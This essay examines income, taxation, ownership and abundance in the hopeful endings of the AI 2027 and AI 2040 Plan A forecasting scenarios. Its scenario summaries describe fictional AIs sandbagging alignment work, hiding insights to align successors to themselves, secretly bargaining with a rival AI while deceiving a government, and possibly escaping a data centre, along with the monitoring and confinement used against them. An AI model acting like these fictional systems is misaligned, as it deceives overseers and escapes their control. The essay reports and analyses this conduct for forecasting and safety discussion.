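# Ordinary life in the good endings of superintelligence scenarios: income, work, status, politics and purpose

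## The scenarios and how their good endings come about

A narrative AI scenario forecast is a story about how artificial intelligence might develop, told month by month or year by year, with dates, growth figures and often invented companies. Its writers want readers to check whether each step is plausible given the one before. Some of these stories end in catastrophe and some end well. In the good endings, people build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. They survive it, and most of them end up much better off materially than people are today. Their situation has no real precedent. Machines do nearly all the work, so people need another source of income and another way to fill their days, and it isn't obvious how much say they keep over the machines or whoever runs them.

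Two scenarios with benign endings come from the AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the first, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The group published the second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

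The outcome of both scenarios depends on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. This is hard because developers train current AI systems rather than writing them line by line. A company can set down the goals and rules it wants in a document (Kokotajlo and colleagues call it the Spec, short for specification) and train the AI on it, but it can't then look inside the system to confirm that the AI has adopted them. An AI that follows the rules only while someone is watching may behave the same in every test as one that accepts them. An AI whose real goals differ from the intended ones is misaligned.

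Basic income is a regular cash payment from the state that doesn't depend on working. It is universal if everyone receives it. People in both scenarios need something like it because most paid work disappears.

### Forecasting by telling a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and then kept writing what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded their draft and started over many times. They drew on expert interviews, trend extrapolation and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies.

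The invented detail is deliberate. By late 2027 the AIs in the story outperform the best humans in most fields, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing their strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They chose specific moves anyway, because a forecast in which a superhuman AI finds some unspecified way to win gives readers nothing to argue with. Policy researchers can instead compare several futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* by consulting experts and systematically identifying the factors that could vary. This method covers more possibilities but tests each chain of events less closely.

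The AI Futures Project tests policy proposals by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, which it calls "scenario scrutiny". As Hamamoto (2026) summarises the idea in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL on the 2026 scenario and its supplements, most AI policy proposals fail this test, turning out to be messier or less likely to work than their backers admitted.

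Writing this way has a built-in bias, though. Suppose a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given everything before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. It may still beat every other story of equal detail, which is why it's a reasonable one to write, but something else will probably happen. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review in a single-author series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the views are the reviewer's own), adds that surprises mostly push in one direction. A war or a sudden regulation can slow AI down by more than a breakthrough can speed it up. So the reviewer accepts a story in which humans lose control at the end of 2027 as likelier than any other single story, but puts the midpoint of the plausible dates around 2030 or 2031. (The reviewer's own likeliest date for the loss of control is slightly later,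 in 2028.)

Readers can also compare the story with actual events. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed it had predicted in *AI 2027*.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The plot concerns OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the US race to build advanced AI, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build the next, and by September 2027 it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. Nobody finds conclusive proof, but the company's monitors notice that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs their workings, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. A memo about this leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The government puts several of its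 own people on an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, the successor wins everyone's trust, and people get very rich before the AI kills almost all of them with biological weapons in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. For much of 2028, an ordinary person couldn't tell which ending they were in. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe that year's job losses in nearly the same words in both, with AIs in government managing the transition so well that people are "happy to be replaced".

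In the slowdown ending, people are saved because researchers uncover Agent-4's deception and shut it down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links half a million copies of Agent-4, so the copies have to message each other in English, which weaker AIs can read. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions. The copies can't coordinate on a story, and they contradict one another. From the contradictions, the researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly figured out how neural networks like itself function inside, and had hidden this so that it could align the next AI to itself.

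A series of replacements follows:

- **Safer-1** (late 2027) reasons in readable English, and the team avoids training those written thoughts to look nice, so that they stay an honest record. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, against 70-fold for Agent-4. It's still misaligned, but it can't plot without the researchers reading about it.
- **Safer-2** (January 2028) has the goals its developers intended. They get there by trying a training method, reading the resulting AI's thoughts, comparing those with the Spec, and trying again.
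- **Safer-3** (February 2028) beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Humans can't follow its reasoning any more, but Safer-2 can.
- **Safer-4** (April 2028) is the superintelligence. Safer-3 designed it.

Each model oversees the next, so trust in each one depends on the model before it. By April 2028 AIs have written most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers know they won't get a second try if it isn't. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because of competition from China.

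OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown, so the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five US companies closest behind it and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the government direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The US and China both start building robot factories and new weapons.

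Then, in July 2028, the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and proposes a bargain. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and mostly gets its way on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest of space. They present the deal to the public as a peace treaty. The two countries begin to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only an AI bound to enforce the treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only the public version.

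Relief at the treaty lifts the US Vice President in the polls, and he wins the November 2028 election easily. By then both parties have promised a basic income to anyone who loses a job. During 2029 robots become commonplace, cures arrive for many diseases, and poverty ends even in developing countries. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the superintelligences on both sides had planned for years. Countries join a world government with United Nations branding, under US control, and people start to settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect further and far more dramatic change by about 2035, with an outcome that most people would find very positive compared with what they expected in 2025.

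### How much luck the slowdown ending needs

Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the slowdown ending as a forecast, and in two appendices they warn readers against taking it as advice. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then returned to the October 2027 vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there. They think slowing down is the better vote, but they reject many of the other choices in the story. They concede that the ending depends on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and their list of what it takes to "successfully muddle through" starts with luck and ends with "virtuous people winning power struggles".

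MIRI's reviewer thinks this is still too generous. The reviewer finds only the race ending realistic, says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles", and thinks readers should treat it as "an exercise in hope". One of the reviewer's reasons is that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might vote to shut it down and will have copied itself out of the data centre beforehand. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered an escape and guessed that an AI in Agent-4's position would see more to lose than to gain, since someone would eventually notice. They also listed reasons why they might be wrong, and nobody has evidence to settle the question.

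The reviewer's doubts about people are harder to answer. Political leaders used to managing humans will respond to a "misaligned" model by calling for better oversight, when they need a model that is built differently. If one country rolls back its models, the other overtakes it, and if both pause, enthusiasts take the models to a third country. Yet the slowdown ending needs the US government to merge rival companies without a court fight and the Chinese government to keep trusting an AI that is deceiving it, all within about nine months of the vote. There is also a technical worry that once developers choose models whose written thoughts seem safe, they are also selecting for models that are good at seeming safe.

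The AI Futures Project's own later estimates support the sceptics. *AI 2040* sketches a path named Plan C, in which the leading US company pauses briefly and then resumes, and refers readers to the slowdown ending, the happy one, for what might come next. According to Hamamoto, four of the six authors put the odds that misaligned AI takes over on that path at about even or higher. Larsen and Kokotajlo say roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean about even, Brendan Halstead about a third and Ryan Greenblatt about 20%.

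Most of this is about whether anyone reaches the ending, not what life would be like for those who did. But the reviewer also can't see what would keep politics stable in the good years, when there is no rogue superintelligence to impose order, people fear oligarchy, and some think that owning an AI is slavery.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project moved from forecasting to advice with *AI 2040* (2026), released on 9 July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Larsen led the work, with Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as co-authors. Scott Alexander wrote parts of it but is not a listed author. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which he speaks only for himself, calls the scenario a "wish list". He explains that the writers had Americans make only good decisions, while every other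 country behaves as it realistically would, including by cheating.

Without a slowdown, the world of the story would get superintelligence in 2030. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 US election, and in 2029 the new president proposes that the US and China slow down together. China accepts because its leaders share the American fears about social upheaval and rogue AI, and because they are losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

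Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on tracking hardware. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and the data centres that hold them are too big and power-hungry to hide easily. According to Hamamoto's account of the October 2026 version of the scenario, in the first year chip makers and data-centre owners declare their large purchases and sales, each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and all training of new models stops. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Most other countries then join.

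In 2030 research restarts under four principles, which Kokotajlo sets out in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. *Buy time* means steady yearly progress, with no sudden leap in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. *Total research transparency* means that companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. *Diffusing AI broadly* means that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and no small group holds a monopoly. *Reversibility* means that new data centres must be easy to destroy in case the deal collapses, because the world will have many more chips by then and a renewed race would run faster than the original one. In the scenario the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, each within reach of the rival's military, so that a country that breaks the deal loses its computing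 power.

Companies keep improving AI until 2035, when it matches or surpasses top human experts in every field and the participating countries pause further advances. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment and many other tasks, and economic growth funds a citizen's dividend, a regular payment from AI-generated wealth. Hamamoto reports that every American adult receives it, while people in other countries get far smaller sums. Safety during the pause depends mainly on confinement. Data-centre connections are so slow that copying an AI out over the network would take decades, guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies and countries monitor each other and report anything suspicious to humans. Astral Codex Ten stresses that these measures couldn't contain a superintelligence, which is why the countries pause before building one. In 2040, once researchers are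 confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them a final say over dangerous systems such as nuclear weapons, and cautious development of superintelligence begins.

Alexander prefers 2040 to 2060 because a slow plan can also fail. Arms-control treaties tend to lapse after a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could turn them into a decisive advantage in somewhat more than ten years. Chips also keep improving, so a university laboratory could one day train a dangerous AI, and no inspector could keep track. The hurry ends once trustworthy AIs guard the weapons. Alexander says the story moves to superintelligence straight after the handover only for narrative flow, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

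The group doesn't expect any of this to happen. In the July 2026 interview, the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Hamamoto finds a range of 3–15% in the October 2026 version, where the most likely path is a near-full-speed race, at 25–50%. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

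Adopting the plan would not guarantee its ending either. Lifland's median estimates, for a Plan A that starts in early 2029, are a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of a great future. Multiplying that 42% by the October odds of anyone trying Plan A gives a 1% to 6% chance of a great future by this route. This is a crude estimate, since the odds come from five people and the 42% from one. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and likens it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he backs the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

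### The assumption both endings share

Both stories end well because somebody works out how to give AIs safe goals. In one, OpenBrain's researchers produce an aligned Safer-2 about three months after the committee's vote, whereas Plan A allows the whole of the 2030s for this work, and the pause can continue if the problem is still unsolved in 2040.

Kokotajlo now sounds critical of the faster version. When Rodriguez and Cox have him explain why developers can't just fix problems as they appear, his main reason is that the worst failures stay hidden. A capable misaligned AI may realise that it is misaligned and hide this until hiding it no longer matters, so researchers get no quick feedback that they have failed. He also expects them to have to stop and restart several times before reaching superintelligence, and he thinks safety work takes time, much as seat belts add to the price of a car.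 He considers three months absurdly short and says it will probably take more than a year.

Kokotajlo expects alignment to take a few years even in his hopeful case for Plan A, which has a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. AIs also do most of the research in the slowdown ending, and if Safer-1's 20-fold speed-up applied to alignment work as well, three months would hold about five years of progress. But Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years already includes that kind of help. Overall, he thinks that in the real world people won't solve the problem in time.

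An AI also has to be aligned with somebody's wishes. In the slowdown ending, the Spec ranks orders the Oversight Committee has formally approved above those of any individual project leader. In Plan A, developers publish the values they train into their AIs, so outsiders can at least read them.

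## Income when wages disappear

An AI that does exactly what a government wants can still leave most people with nothing to live on. Most incomes today depend on somebody needing the earner's work, and an employer won't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job. In the Plan A scenario, as excerpted in *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* from the financial news service Benzinga, 60 million AI agents work around the clock at 20 times human speed by 2033. That equals the working hours of about five billion full-time employees, some thirty times the US labour force.

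Economists track the value of human work by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and companies). Fortune (2026) reports that the US labour share fell to 52.8% in 2026, the lowest since government records began in 1947, while profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. AI isn't the main reason so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told the magazine that the productivity gains behind the shift largely predate the AI boom, though he thinks the share could fall below 50%.

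Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, modelled what AI might do to that share by 2030. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows 15% a year, and the labour share drops from 60% to 45% (they measure it differently from the government series). Total pay can still rise in such an economy, because output has to grow by only a third to offset that drop, which takes about two years at 15% a year. The benign endings go much further, to a point where most people no longer live on wages.

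### What could replace a wage

The state can pay everyone a basic income, or pay only people who have lost their jobs, as unemployment insurance does. It can also set up a public fund that owns shares or other assets on everyone's behalf and splits the earnings equally, so payments rise and fall with what the fund earns. Or people can own capital themselves, in accounts under their own names, and live on the returns or sell the assets.

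These ideas predate AI. Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797) proposed giving everyone a capital grant of £15 at the age of 21 and an income of £10 a year from the age of 50, funded by a tax on inheritances.

People often use these names loosely. Plan A's citizen's dividend is a basic income for adults. The name suggests a share of a public fund's earnings, but the government in the scenario owns no such fund and pays the dividend from fees it collects. Scott Alexander mentions in his Astral Codex Ten post that somebody warned him against using the term "UBI".

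### Payments in the slowdown ending

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the US government moves through several of these arrangements in about two years. It sends out one-off relief payments in 2027, the promise to people who lose their jobs follows in the 2028 campaign, and by 2029 those without work collect a "generous basic income". "UBI and foreign aid" end poverty in developing countries.

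One-off payments help with a shock that people expect to end. The three rounds of cheques the US government sent during the Covid pandemic came to $3,200 per adult, which is less than three weeks of median full-time pay, and somebody whose occupation has disappeared needs that much every month.

The 2028 promise is larger, but it depends on the government deciding who has lost a job. Someone who leaves school in 2029 hasn't lost one, and neither has a parent who was about to go back to work. A translator whose rates have fallen by 80% technically still has a job. If the payment stops when a person finds work, it also discourages people from taking the few jobs that remain. These problems are tolerable at 5% unemployment, because few people are affected and most of them soon find another job. At 50%, the government would be making a huge number of contentious decisions to exclude a shrinking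 minority, and it would be simpler to pay everyone. So the move from a payment for job loss to a general basic income is believable, though its speed is optimistic.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't put a figure on "generous", but they say the money will come from the AI companies, which will soon provide almost all government revenue through taxes or perhaps nationalisation. They also expect wealth inequality to soar, as people who held the right AI investments become much richer than everyone else. So in this ending, the state supports most people, while a minority lives on its investments.

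### How large the dividend is in Plan A

The published figures for Plan A's dividend conflict. In Alexander's post, it starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga quotes the scenario as starting the dividend at $45,000 for every American adult in 2032 and raising it to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

The second set is the one to use. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast in which Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean discuss their plan, gives the same $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. The $45,000 also appears in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a detailed and mostly friendly review on the forum LessWrong. Alexander's numbers may come from an earlier draft.

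He pegs the dividend to compute (computing capacity) because the prices of most other things are collapsing. The 64-fold rise from $25,000 to $1.6 million does match three years of four-fold growth in compute, the most the scenario's governments allow. His figures therefore look like a dividend that rises in step with compute from 2032, the year the published version begins, with the first payment misdated by a year.

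The plan is advice, but the AI Futures Project presents its effects, including the dividend, as predictions. The published figures imply the following totals for about 270 million adults. The output column is a rough estimate that assumes the US economy grows from about $31 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in 2031, then by 50% in 2032 and 80% in each later year. The 50% and 80% rates come from readers' reports of the scenario.

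| Year | Dividend per adult | Total cost | US output (estimate) | Cost as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | $12 trillion | $60 trillion | 20% |
| 2035 | $1 million | $270 trillion | $350 trillion | 77% |
| 2040 | $10 million | $2,700 trillion | $6,600 trillion | 41% |

The dividend in the first row is ambitious but not absurd. Governments in the US already spend more than a third of GDP, and the dividend could replace some of what they now pay in pensions and benefits.

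The 2035 row is much harder to accept. The share would be 86% if output started from $36 trillion in 2031, or 69% if it started from $45 trillion, so in either case the state would be passing most of the economy's output through its own accounts to citizens. People couldn't spend all of that money, because an economy that quadruples its robots every year has to put a large part of its output into building them. If the money goes to households, they have to save enough to pay for the robots, so a million-dollar dividend would in effect be partly an investment account.

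### Where the growth in the dividend comes from

Between 2032 and 2035 the published dividend rises 22-fold, while output, growing 80% a year, rises a little less than six-fold. If the dividend stayed a constant share of output, the 2035 payment would be about $262,000. To pay $1 million instead, the government has to nearly quadruple the share of output it pays out in those three years.

Alexander's version can't work if its dollars are ordinary ones. It needs a 64-fold increase in two years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold in that time. Paying out a larger share of output couldn't supply the remaining 16-fold increase. A payment of $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans costs $8.5 trillion, and if the share starts at 8% of output, 16 times that is 128%.

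That leaves the two adjustments he mentions. A deflation adjustment restates a sum in the prices of an earlier year. If prices fall to a tenth of their old level, a payment of $100,000 buys what $1 million used to buy, and a writer can fairly report it as $1 million. But real output growth already allows for falling prices, so the adjustment explains the gap only if the things people buy get cheaper much faster than the economy's products in general, including robots and chips.

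The compute peg raises a similar difficulty. Suppose each person is entitled to a fixed fraction of the country's computing capacity, and capacity grows 64-fold. Each person then gets 64 times as much computing, but it's worth 64 times as much money only if the price of computing doesn't fall, and prices usually fall when supply grows that fast. People who want to run AIs get the full benefit, but anyone who would rather sell the entitlement to buy a house may get very little of it.

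Most economists also expect AI to slow price rises (disinflation) rather than lower the general price level, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. This forecast covers the next few years, not an economy of billions of robots, but nobody has yet seen the kind of deflation that the large figures depend on.

Many readers reject the growth rates. The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, a newsletter from a group that studies how to share AI's gains, notes that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how quickly AI spreads and how much automated research yields. The LessWrong reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60% a year under the looser restrictions that governments would probably settle for. If the dividend stayed a constant share of output, it would grow at those rates from $45,000 in 2032 to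 between $99,000 and $184,000 in 2035.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi calls the economic projections "overly optimistic, but not crazy" and thinks the plan would survive much weaker growth. That is true of the dividend, because an American adult with $99,000 a year doesn't need wages, and the argument for the payment doesn't depend on the extra $900,000.

### Taxing an economy with few wages

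An identity sits underneath all these figures:

payment per head = tax rate × (AI and capital income) ÷ population

The equation applies to any payment the state funds from taxes on capital, and it leaves out the state's other spending. As a fraction of output per head, the payment equals the tax rate times capital's share of income. A society can increase the payment by raising the tax rate, letting more income go to capital, or growing output per head.

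Paying every American $25,000 in 2025 would cost $8.5 trillion, over a quarter of GDP. Capital received roughly 47% of income, based on the recent labour share, so the tax on it would have to be about 58%, before any other government spending. In the extreme case that Jones and colleagues describe, five years of 15% growth double the economy and capital's share is 55%. The bill then falls to 14% of GDP, and the necessary tax rate to about 25%. The rate would be somewhat higher in practice, because part of capital's income goes on replacing worn-out equipment. So a payment that keeps people out of poverty needs several years of fast growth, but not the growth rates of Plan A.

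The 58% overstates the burden while most people still have wages, because many of them would return part of the payment in higher taxes, leaving a net cost far below the total. As wages disappear, fewer recipients pay any tax, so the net cost rises towards the full amount just as the government loses its usual source of revenue. The US federal government raises most of its revenue from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on pay. These are easy to collect because employers deduct them and workers can't easily move their jobs to another country. Capital income is harder to tax. In the US, an owner whose shares rise in value owes nothing until they sell, and a company can book its profits in a low-tax country.

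There is also the question of how good AI has to be before its profits can carry a basic income. A stripped-down model gives a definite answer. Divide the economy's work into tasks, some of which machines already do. Suppose AI makes machines g times as productive at those tasks but takes over no new ones, and that the owners of the AI go on charging the old prices. The cost of the automated work then falls to 1/g of what it was, and the owners keep the difference. If automated work makes up a share *a* of GDP, the state takes a share *t* of the extra profit, and the basic income costs a share *b* of GDP, the profits cover the payment when

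g ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − b ÷ (a × t))

If automated work makes up 40% of GDP and the basic income takes 10%, a 50% tax can fund the payments once AI makes machines twice as productive. With a 30% tax, AI has to make them six times as productive. At 25% or less, no AI is productive enough, because the tax raises too little even when the work costs nothing to do. A payment of $25,000 is 27% of GDP and requires a tax above 68%, however productive the machines become.

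Assuming a fixed set of automated tasks makes the requirement too strict, since each new task that AI takes over adds to the profits. The assumption about prices makes it too lenient. If several companies sell similar AI, they undercut each other and their profits shrink towards nothing. People then benefit from lower prices rather than payments, and a tax on AI profits raises little.

Plan A has this problem by design. Once its companies publish their research, their advantage over competitors "evaporates", according to a passage of the scenario that the LessWrong reviewer quotes. Taxing their profits would therefore be a poor way to support a country. The government instead raises money from the scarcity that the treaty creates. The participating countries cap both the number of robots and computing capacity, and companies, which badly want more of both, have to buy permits. The government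 pays out the majority of the permit fees as the dividend.

In the first year, permit fees would roughly cover the dividend. The US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit costs on the order of $200,000. If companies paid this every year for every robot, the fees would come to $16 trillion, while the dividend would cost $12 trillion. If they paid only once, when a robot entered service, the fees would be about $12 trillion, because the cap quadruples each year and three-quarters of the robots would be new. Companies would also pay for permits on computing capacity equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

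A fee of this kind has an advantage over most taxes. Taxes on profits or savings can discourage investment, but the treaty already limits the number of robots, so as long as companies want more permits than there are, the fee raises money without reducing what they build. It also holds up wages in physical jobs for a while, because employers have to count the permit in the price of a robot.

The disadvantage is that a safety limit becomes a source of household income. The negotiators set the cap to stop a dangerous race, but voters would soon learn which level pays them most. The reviewer expects the US parties to split over it, with Democrats wanting a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. The reviewer also thinks 2032 is rather late for the cap to reduce the harm to workers, having guessed that a large shock to employment would arrive around 2031 without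 regulation.

### Receiving money or owning the machines

The case for ownership is that as wages shrink, a legislature has to vote for each increase in a transfer, while a shareholder's income rises without a vote when more of the economy's income goes to capital. This difference causes the inequality in the slowdown ending, where everyone gets the basic income but only some people own shares. Ownership also gives people some protection against losing their support, since taking somebody's property is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

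The sums needed are very large, however. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2026 that would put half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales into public ownership. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and pay every American $1,000 a year from an expected 5% dividend (Fortune, 2026). To pay $25,000 each at the same rate, it would need $170 trillion, roughly the net worth of all American households in 2025. Voluntary gifts would provide much less. According to Benzinga, OpenAI reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a "universal basic capital" that shares out a slice of AI wealth. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth about $150 per American and might pay each of them $7 a year.

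These funds could grow very large if AI companies did, and then $1,000 would be only the start. But they are a bet on particular companies. In the Plan A scenario, AI transforms the economy while AI companies lose their edge, and Larsen and Dean discuss in their podcast why AI stocks might underperform. A citizen with shares in the leading laboratories could do badly in the future that the shares were supposed to insure against. Shares in the whole economy would be safer, but a fund that size would cost far more to assemble.

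Somebody also has to pay for the capital. Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, modelled a programme that boosts the savings of working-class people. Low-skilled millennials and members of Generation X ended up better off, but in the long run the programme lowered growth and welfare through deadweight loss, the output lost when taxes and transfers change how people behave. Some of this cost should fade in a benign ending, where there is little paid work left for taxes to discourage. The effect on saving would remain, and saving matters a great deal in an economy that is building robots as fast as it can.

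Individuals can lose their capital, too. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A public fund that can't sell its assets avoids this, but then citizens don't control the assets, and the government that runs the fund again pays them.

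Timing is a reason to do both, because people can build up capital only while they have wages to save or the state has wages to tax. According to the Windfall Trust, Anthropic has proposed starting capital accounts and wage insurance now. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a worker has to take a lower-paid job. Larger unemployment benefits would follow if joblessness reached recession levels. Payments resembling a basic income, along with new kinds of tax, would come only if unemployment went beyond anything on record. The last step is the weak point, because an economy changing as quickly as the one in *AI 2027* could pass from the second stage to the third within months, which is too little time for a legislature to design a new tax system.

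In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Jacobs and Imas, both economists at Google DeepMind, compare eleven policies for such a transition. They judge each policy separately on people's welfare and on their agency and democratic power, and also on how feasible it is and how well it would hold up in different futures. Separating welfare from agency is useful because a cash payment and a block of shares can produce the same income but give people different amounts of say over where it comes from.

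Politicians have begun to campaign on these ideas. In April 2026, Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, announced an "AI dividend". The money would fund direct payments to Americans, and some would go into the workforce, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The plan is a response to possible job losses, and it depends on AI greatly raising productivity and concentrating wealth.

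In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores justifies the payment as the public's share of the gains from AI, because AI companies have built their wealth on "our data, our ideas, our work". Basic-income campaigners often don't argue this way. On Bores's view, the payment is a return on something people contributed, and they deserve it whether or not they are poor. But the companies trained their models on writing from all over the world, so the argument gives a teacher in Lagos as good a claim as a teacher in Buffalo.

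### Payments across borders

Most countries would struggle to replace lost wages, because a state can only tax income it can reach. If the AI companies, data centres and robot factories are in the US and China, a government elsewhere loses the wages it used to tax and gains almost no capital income to tax instead. It then depends on money from abroad.

In Plan A, the US government also sends money abroad. Benzinga reports payments to about 4 billion adults in the rest of the world, averaging $1,200 per person per year at first and reaching $10,000 by 2035. China's citizens don't receive them, because China is having its own AI boom. The payments initially cost $4.8 trillion a year, more than twenty times what rich governments gave in official aid in 2025. Together with the American dividend, they come to about $17 trillion a year, slightly more than the robot permits alone could raise in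 2032.

A payment of $1,200 a year would make an enormous difference to the poorest people. It comes to $3.29 a day, slightly above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, and a dollar buys more in poor countries than in the US. Parents would have to share the money with children who get no payment, so the first payments wouldn't lift every family over the line, but $10,000 a year would. Ending poverty in developing countries through basic income and foreign aid, as the slowdown ending describes, is therefore affordable, but somebody would have to choose to pay for it.

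The gap between countries still widens. An American adult receives about 38 times as much as an adult abroad at the start, and 100 times as much by 2035. If the US government divided the whole 2035 sum equally among everyone it pays, each adult would get about $73,000, more than Americans received in 2032. The AI Futures Project estimates in a footnote that world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and that the dividend makes the average person's real wealth grow about as much. That average could rise 200-fold even if most of the gains went to one country, and under these payments a large part of them goes to the US.

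In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust argues for a global dividend system that would share concentrated AI wealth across borders, so that no single government decides how to share it. She also argues for planning the system before the wealth arrives. The obstacle is that the countries with the AI would have to give up revenue that their own voters could have. Plan A avoids this obstacle by assuming that Americans make good decisions, but even in that scenario American voters keep almost nine-tenths of the money in 2035.

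## Abundance, and what stays scarce

People in the benign endings can buy a great deal with their incomes. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues have fusion power, quantum computers, flying cars and cures for many diseases all arriving in 2029, when cities also become clean and safe. For Plan A, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post describes cancer cures by 2035 and "flying cars or some similarly cool inventions". In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo pictures people in 2036 and 2037 living in apartment blocks that armies of robots have recently built. Everything is cheap, he says, because AIs and robots produce it.

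Cheap robot labour would make some things more abundant than others. It should make furniture, cars and the walls of a house almost free. It should also make fusion power cheaper, because most of the cost would come from building the plant rather than from fuel. It would do much less to lower the price of land. Safe streets depend on policing and on how people treat each other as well as on money, which is why Tokyo is safer than many American cities with higher incomes. Cures are the hardest case, because a discovery has to get through several more stages before it helps anyone.

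### From a discovery to a patient

To develop a drug, researchers identify something in the body that drives a disease, make a molecule that changes it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. They then run trials in people, checking dose and safety in a few dozen volunteers (phase 1), looking for signs that the drug works in perhaps a few hundred patients (phase 2), and comparing it with the existing treatment in a much larger group (phase 3). A regulator then reviews the results, usually for six to ten months, while the company prepares to manufacture the drug in bulk. The whole process commonly takes more than ten years, and human trials take up over half of that time. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, most often because they don't work well enough.

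AI could raise that success rate a great deal by picking better targets and molecules. Up to 2023, drugs that AI had helped to design did unusually well in phase 1 but passed phase 2 about as often as other drugs. Those AIs were far weaker than today's, so their results are weak evidence about success rates in 2029. AI could also find suitable patients, write the application and help the regulator check it. A higher success rate would mean more new drugs, but each would still take as long to test. To learn whether a pill prevents heart attacks, doctors have to wait until enough people who didn't take it have had one, and better AI won't make that happen sooner.

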